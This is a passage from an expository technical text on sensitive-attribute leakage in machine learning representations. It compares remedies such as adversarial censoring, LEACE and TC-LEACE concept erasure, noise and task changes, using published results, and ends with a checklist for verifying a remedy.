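Another objection to guessing is that people don't agree to it and may find the result insulting or wrong. *Algorithmic Gender Prediction Is Illegitimate, But Gender Imputation Can Yield Valid Measurements* (2026) distinguishes between predicting one person's gender and estimating a trait across a group to measure a disparity. The distinction is sound, but it depends on how the data is used. A file that lists each named customer's estimated chance of being Black, such as 67%, can be made for an audit and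 later used for marketing. The method that estimates religious sect in Lebanon could help someone discriminate as well as help an auditor find discrimination.

The opposing argument is that discrimination persists when nobody can measure it. The Dutch agency used its risk profile for 11 years without any data on students' origins. People who suspect discrimination also need evidence of a pattern, which they can rarely collect themselves.

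Guessing is often a poor compromise between the two positions. An audit based on rough guesses protects privacy fairly well, but it may show a gap of 5 points when the true gap is 30, and the organisation can then cite it as proof of its fairness. Guesses that are right 95% of the time make the audit useful but expose people almost as much as asking them would. The privacy objection is strongest when the organisation itself holds the labels, whether guessed or real. It is much weaker when a statistics office already has the data and releases only totals, so where that is possible, privacy is not a good reason to leave discrimination unmeasured.

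## Reducing the leakage

Each remedy acts on one route from the target to the sensitive attribute, so a developer should test first and choose the remedy afterwards.

| What the tests found | Remedy | Leakage that remains |
|---|---|---|
| The representation reveals age, but the output reveals no more than the correlation predicts | Share only the output | What the correlation predicts |
| A correlation in the training data taught the model to respond to signs of age | Rebalance the training data and retrain | The correlation in the population, and features relevant to both traits |
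| A particular input gives age away | Remove or alter that input | Whatever the other inputs reveal |
| The representation reveals age, and recipients need the representation | Censor it, or erase age from it | What the target reveals, and often more that a stronger classifier can find |
| The developer can't list every attribute that might be sensitive | Add noise | Less about everything, including the target |
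| The target itself gives age away | Drop or replace the task | What the new target reveals, if there is one |

No change to the representation can remove the fundamental leakage without making the output less accurate on the same population. A yes-or-no output reveals nothing about age if the classifier labels equal shares of both age groups as graduates. But 60% of the younger people and 30% of the older ones have degrees. If the classifier labels 45% of each group as graduates, it must miss at least 75 younger graduates and wrongly label at least 75 older non-graduates. Any other equal share also gives at least 150 mistakes, so even a developer with perfect information can't hide age from the output and get above 85% accuracy.

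### Sharing less, rebalancing and changing the inputs

Sharing only the output is the simplest remedy when the excess leakage is confined to the representation. In the earlier example, the frozen features predicted age with an AUC of 0.82. Running the whole model on the user's phone and sending only the score would reduce this to 0.62, and sending only "degree" or "no degree" would reduce it to 0.59. The recipient then can't use the representation for anything else. This remedy doesn't help with the classifier that favours mentions of student loans, because its excess leakage is in the output.

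A model retrained on rebalanced data may still encode the attribute. In *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, Elazar and Goldberg (2018) trained networks to predict a tweet's sentiment, then trained a new classifier to predict the tweeter's race from the networks' representations. When one racial group wrote 80% of the tweets with one sentiment and 20% of those with the other, the new classifier was right 73.5% of the time. With balanced training data it was still right 64.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In networks trained to predict whether a tweet mentioned another user, balancing the data only reduced the accuracy of predicting the tweeter's age from 59.7% to 59.4%.

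Removing an input that reveals the trait is worth trying when the tester can identify it. For example, deleting graduation years from CVs should make older graduates harder to spot. The signal is harder to locate in images, so Sutariya and Petersen tried three general changes to chest X-rays: blanking out everything except the lungs (masking), cropping the image to a rectangle around them, and evening out the local contrast. They trained networks to detect disease on MIMIC-CXR and tested them on both MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert. The table gives the AUCs.

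| Images | Race, MIMIC-CXR | Race, CheXpert | Disease, MIMIC-CXR | Disease, CheXpert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.639 | 0.623 | 0.764 | 0.742 |
| Masked | 0.630 | 0.566 | 0.759 | 0.696 |
| Cropped | 0.641 | 0.593 | 0.763 | 0.738 |
| Contrast evened out | 0.642 | 0.624 | 0.765 | 0.738 |

Sutariya and Petersen recommend cropping the images, which lowered the AUC for race on CheXpert with almost no loss in diagnostic performance but had no effect on MIMIC-CXR. They used CheXpert only for evaluation, so the output layer that predicted race was trained on MIMIC-CXR images. The lower AUC on CheXpert may mean only that what this layer learned didn't carry over to CheXpert. Training a new output layer on CheXpert would show whether cropping reduces the information about race in the model's representation.

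### Adversarial censoring

*Censoring* means training a model so that a named attribute is hard to read from its representation. The most common method sets two networks against each other:

1. An encoder turns each CV into a representation, and an output layer predicts degree status from it.
2. A second network, the *adversary*, learns to predict age from the same representation.
3. The training procedure adjusts the encoder to make the degree predictions better and the adversary's predictions worse. To do this, it reverses the sign of the adversary's training signal before passing it to the encoder.
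4. The developer repeats steps 2 and 3 until the adversary does no better than guessing, then discards it.

The encoder and output layer therefore minimise

error in predicting degrees - λ × adversary's error in predicting age

where λ sets the strength of the censoring. Brown and colleagues' shortcut testing used the same reversal to vary how strongly a network encoded age.

Song and Shmatikov censored several of their networks in this way and then trained a new classifier to infer the sensitive attribute.

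| Target; sensitive attribute | Target accuracy, before and after | Sensitive attribute, before and after | Guessing the sensitive attribute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces: gender; race | 90.4%, 90.2% | 62.2%, 53.3% | 42.5% |
| Tweets: author's age; identity | 76.2%, 58.0% | 38.5%, 34.3% | 6.9% |
| Medical records: illness; age | 84.3%, 80.2% | 32.5%, 32.0% | 16.0% |
| Scenes: indoors or outdoors; type | 91.4%, 90.8% | 31.0%, 12.6% | 1.4% |

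On faces, censoring removed almost half of the advantage over guessing, with little harm to the classifier. On tweets, it ruined the age classifier and still left the author identifiable. One possible reason is that the tweets came from only 151 people. Recognising someone's style is a good way to predict their age, so a network that can't recognise style may predict age poorly.

An attacker can undo some of the censoring. Song and Shmatikov trained an ordinary network to predict race, then trained another model to translate the censored representation into that network's internal numbers. This raised the accuracy for race from 53.3% to 59.4%, close to the original 62.2%. Stronger censoring didn't help, and on faces it made race easier to infer. Censoring the last layer also leaves the earlier layers readable, and nobody can censor an attribute that doesn't vary in the training data.

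Song and Shmatikov conclude that censoring can't suppress this kind of information, but their own results include an exception. A second method, which also penalises the representation for keeping information about the input in general, reduced the accuracy for scene types to 2.3%, and the translation attack raised it only to 3.1%. Accuracy on the target fell by less than two points. On faces, though, the second method did no better than the first.

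### Why the adversary's score is not enough

Elazar and Goldberg showed that it is unsafe to stop when the adversary fails, even though the training aims for that failure. In their experiments, the adversary's accuracy ended up close to 50%, which is no better than guessing. To check for remaining leakage, they then froze the encoder and trained a new classifier with the same design on the same tweets.

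| Task; trait | Trait read without censoring | Trait read after censoring | Task accuracy, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment; race | 64.5% | 56.0% | 67.4%, 64.7% |
| Mentions another user; race | 71.5% | 63.1% | 81.2%, 81.5% |
| Mentions another user; gender | 60.1% | 58.5% | 77.5%, 75.6% |
| Mentions another user; age | 59.4% | 57.3% | 74.7%, 72.5% |

The new classifier probably did better than the adversary because it learned from a fixed representation, while the adversary had to learn from one that training kept changing to defeat it. The new classifier did even better on tweets not used in the censoring, scoring 59.7% for race in the sentiment network, compared with 56.0%.

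Elazar and Goldberg tried larger adversaries, stronger censoring and several adversaries at once. Five adversaries reduced the 56.0% to 54.8%, but with ten the network couldn't learn the task at all, and no setting worked best for every trait. They also found that the tweets whose writers' race could still be predicted contained rarer words. Those words may have appeared too rarely in training for the encoder to learn to hide what they reveal.

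The race labels make this a hard test because an algorithm assigned them from the author's location and choice of words, so wording predicts them better than it would predict self-reported race. This doesn't apply to the age and gender results.

### Erasing an attribute from a finished representation

Censoring requires retraining. *Concept erasure* usually changes a representation that already exists, which is convenient for a hospital that wants to share the output of someone else's image model. The standard linear method is LEACE (least-squares concept erasure). To erase age, the developer:

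1. rescales the representation so that its numbers are uncorrelated and vary equally
2. finds the direction that runs from the older people's average to the younger people's average
3. removes each person's position along that direction
4. reverses the rescaling.

In symbols, a representation E with average μ and covariance matrix Σ becomes

E - Σ^½ P Σ^-½ (E - μ)

where P picks out the direction found in step 2. The two age groups then have the same average, and a linear classifier trained on those people can do no better than give everyone the same answer. The guarantee is only approximate for new people, and it doesn't cover classifiers that use curved boundaries.

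Erasure also has a side effect when the erased attribute is correlated with the target. Suppose a degree score averages 1 for graduates and 0 for non-graduates, whatever their age. If 60% of younger people and 30% of older people have degrees, the two age groups average 0.6 and 0.3. Erasure has to make these averages equal. If it does this by lowering younger people's scores by 0.3 relative to older people's, older graduates will score higher than younger graduates, and the score will reveal age among people with the same degree status.

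If the scores are bell-shaped and the error rates are those of the running example, such a shift would bring the selection rates from 56% and 38% to about 49% and 45%. But the classifier would correctly identify 86% of the older graduates and only 72% of the younger ones, and its overall accuracy would fall from 80% to 77%.

In *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) prove that when the target and the attribute are correlated, linear erasure either removes the linear signal of the target or leaves a linear difference between groups with the same target value. They propose a variant, TC-LEACE, that removes only the differences among people with the same target value. In the running example, it would erase what separates younger from older graduates and younger from older non-graduates, but keep the correlation between age and degrees.

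They tried both methods on 19,237 chest X-rays from a New Zealand hospital. The target was a collapsed lung and the sensitive attribute was a chest tube, which reveals past treatment. The two are strongly correlated: 88% of images with a tube show a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of the others. These are the AUCs with RAD-DINO's representation:

| | Untreated | LEACE | TC-LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
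| Collapsed lung, linear classifier | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Collapsed lung, flexible classifier | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |
| Chest tube, all patients | 0.934 | 0.804 | 0.857 |
| Chest tube, patients with the same diagnosis | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |

The true diagnosis alone predicts a tube with an AUC of 0.886. After LEACE, the representation's AUC for predicting a tube across all patients is lower than that, so this comparison alone would suggest no excess leakage. Among patients with the same diagnosis, however, the representation still predicts the tube with an AUC of 0.771. TC-LEACE leaves about as much excess leakage but damages the linear diagnosis far less.

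The figures for patients without a collapsed lung are uncertain because few of them had a tube. He and colleagues also tested 85 pairs of traits in photographs of celebrities, most of them weakly correlated. In that test, LEACE removed less than 10% of the excess leakage, and TC-LEACE had an advantage only for the strongly correlated pairs. Another published remedy subtracts the average difference between the groups. Among patients with the same diagnosis, it made the tube easier to detect than it was in the untreated X-ray representations.

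### Erasure against stronger classifiers

Several recent methods try to keep even flexible classifiers from recovering the attribute. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) compresses the representation into fewer dimensions while making the groups' distributions match. The fewer dimensions it keeps, the harder the attribute is to recover, and in some settings a newly trained classifier does little better than guessing.

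Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, remove the attribute gradually. Their method trains an encoder to reduce a measure of dependence that also detects nonlinear relationships, rearranges the result to make the task information easier to find, and repeats both steps. A developer can therefore track how much accuracy the classifier loses in each round and stop when the loss is too large. They report better task performance than earlier methods at every level of erasure.

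*Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) gives two conditions under which only the attribute is lost: the new representation is independent of the attribute, and the original input can be rebuilt exactly from the representation and the attribute together. Real networks will meet both conditions only approximately.

Even ideal erasure wouldn't eliminate the effects of the correlation. He and colleagues prove that if a representation is fully independent of an attribute correlated with the target, but still useful for predicting the target, it must reveal the attribute among people with the same target value. For degrees and age, the 85% limit on accuracy would also apply.

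### Why some attribute always leaks

All these methods need a list of attributes to remove. A more ambitious goal is a representation that reveals the target and nothing else, which the theorem by Stadler and colleagues mentioned earlier usually rules out. Let X be the input, Y the target label, Z the representation and S any other attribute. They measure usefulness and leakage in bits:

U = log₂ (success in guessing Y from Z / success in guessing Y without Z)

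L(S) = log₂ (success in guessing S from Y and Z / success in guessing S from Y alone)

The theorem assumes that the input never settles the label, so P(Y = y | X = x) > 0 for every input x and every label y. Then, for any limit γ, these two statements can't both be true:

- L(S) ≤ γ for every attribute S
- U > γ

In other words, if a representation's usefulness is some number of bits, it must leak at least that many bits about some attribute, beyond what the label reveals. Suppose a representation lets people guess correctly 80% of the time whether someone has a degree, compared with 55% for always answering "no degree". Its usefulness is log₂(0.80 / 0.55) = 0.54 bits, so there is some attribute that people can guess correctly at least 1.45 times as often with the representation and the label as with the label alone.

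The theorem doesn't rule out hiding a particular attribute, such as age, but hiding one attribute can expose another. For each of their face-labelling tasks, Stadler and colleagues censored the attribute that leaked most. Its leakage fell, but another attribute's leakage rose. In every case they still found an attribute whose leakage exceeded the network's usefulness for its own task.

The assumption suits subjective labels such as "attractive" better than recorded facts. If every CV stated correctly whether its author had a degree, a developer could use that fact alone as the representation, which would be perfectly useful and reveal nothing beyond the label. Stadler and colleagues leave open what is possible when the input determines the label for only some people.

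They also suggest counting only attributes that someone could identify efficiently. That might allow a better trade-off, but it would need a new proof and would no longer guarantee that the representation reveals nothing else. Neither change would affect the fundamental leakage.

### Adding noise or dropping the task

A developer can limit leakage about every attribute, including those not identified in advance, by adding noise to each person's representation before sharing it. The noise in ordinary differentially private training is not enough, because it protects only the training records.

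Stadler and colleagues show that adding noise to the representation involves the same trade-off. Noise that limits the extra leakage to ε bits for every attribute also limits usefulness to ε bits. Suppose a developer wants to prevent anyone's guesses about any attribute from improving by more than a tenth. Guesses about degrees then can't improve by more than a tenth either, so they can go from 55% correct to at most 60.5%.

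Adding noise to the output is also a poor trade-off in the running example. If the developer reverses one answer in ten at random, accuracy in predicting degrees falls from 80% to 74%, while accuracy in predicting age falls only from 59% to about 57%.

When the target itself reveals too much about another trait, the remaining option is to avoid predicting the target. An employer who switches to a test of job skills, as suggested earlier, should repeat the correlation calculation with the tested skill as the target.

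### Representations that other people will reuse

Some organisations clean a representation once and pass it to several teams, who train their own classifiers on it. The cleaning has to work for tasks the developer didn't foresee. *Back to the Drawing Board for Fair Representation Learning* (Pouget, Jovanović and colleagues, 2024) introduces a benchmark called TransFair to test this. It uses US census data, with sex as the sensitive attribute, and health records, with age above or below 60. Each dataset has one task for training the representation and four others for testing it.

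The five methods tested did reasonably well on tasks closely related to the training task and much worse on unrelated ones. On the health records, some of the representations meant to be fair produced a larger gap between predictions for the age groups than the untreated data did. A method that only has to serve one task can discard everything else, so success on that task shows little about the others. Pouget and colleagues improved one method's results on unrelated tasks by training it to preserve the original data in general, but this worsened its results on closely related tasks.

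### Fairer decisions from a readable representation

A remedy can also make decisions fairer without hiding the sensitive attribute. In *Fair Text Classification via Transferable Representations*, Leteno, Perrot and colleagues (2025) train one network for the task and another to predict the sensitive attribute, and penalise the first when its internal representation depends on the second's. They tested the method on predicting people's occupations from short biographies. A fairness score out of 100 rose from 85.1 to 89.0 with no loss of accuracy, but a new classifier could still predict gender from the first network's representation 96.5% of the time, down from 98.0%.

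Giving the penalty 100 times its usual weight reduced that figure to 77.7%. Accuracy fell from 82.4% to 81.2%, and the decisions became slightly less fair. On a set of tweets, the same change lowered accuracy by more than seven points but reduced the readability of the author's ethnicity only from 86.9% to 83.0%.

The usual setting may be enough for an employer who keeps the representation in-house and wants more equal decisions, but it would do almost nothing for a service that sends representations to other companies. The second network can learn gender from a different dataset. Leteno and colleagues got nearly the same fairness after training it on artificial sentences, so a developer may not need to collect the sensitive attribute from the people the classifier will be used on.

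### Checking that a remedy worked

The check should use people who played no part in training the model or the remedy. For the degree classifier, it would go as follows:

1. *Retrain the test classifier.* Train new classifiers to predict age from the treated representation, one linear and one flexible, and compare them with the same classifiers on the untreated one. Ignore the score of any adversary used in the censoring.
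2. *Separate the people by degree status.* Report the AUC for age among graduates and among non-graduates. An overall figure below what the true label allows is not enough.
3. *Test other attributes.* Measure sex, ethnicity, health and anything else that could cause harm, before and after the remedy, in case the leakage has moved.
4. *Test everything the recipient receives.* If that includes earlier layers, repeat the first three steps on them.
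5. *Measure the decisions.* Compare selection rates and error rates by age in the population where the classifier will operate, without rebalancing it.
6. *Measure the cost.* Report accuracy for degrees in each age group, and for every other task that will use the representation.
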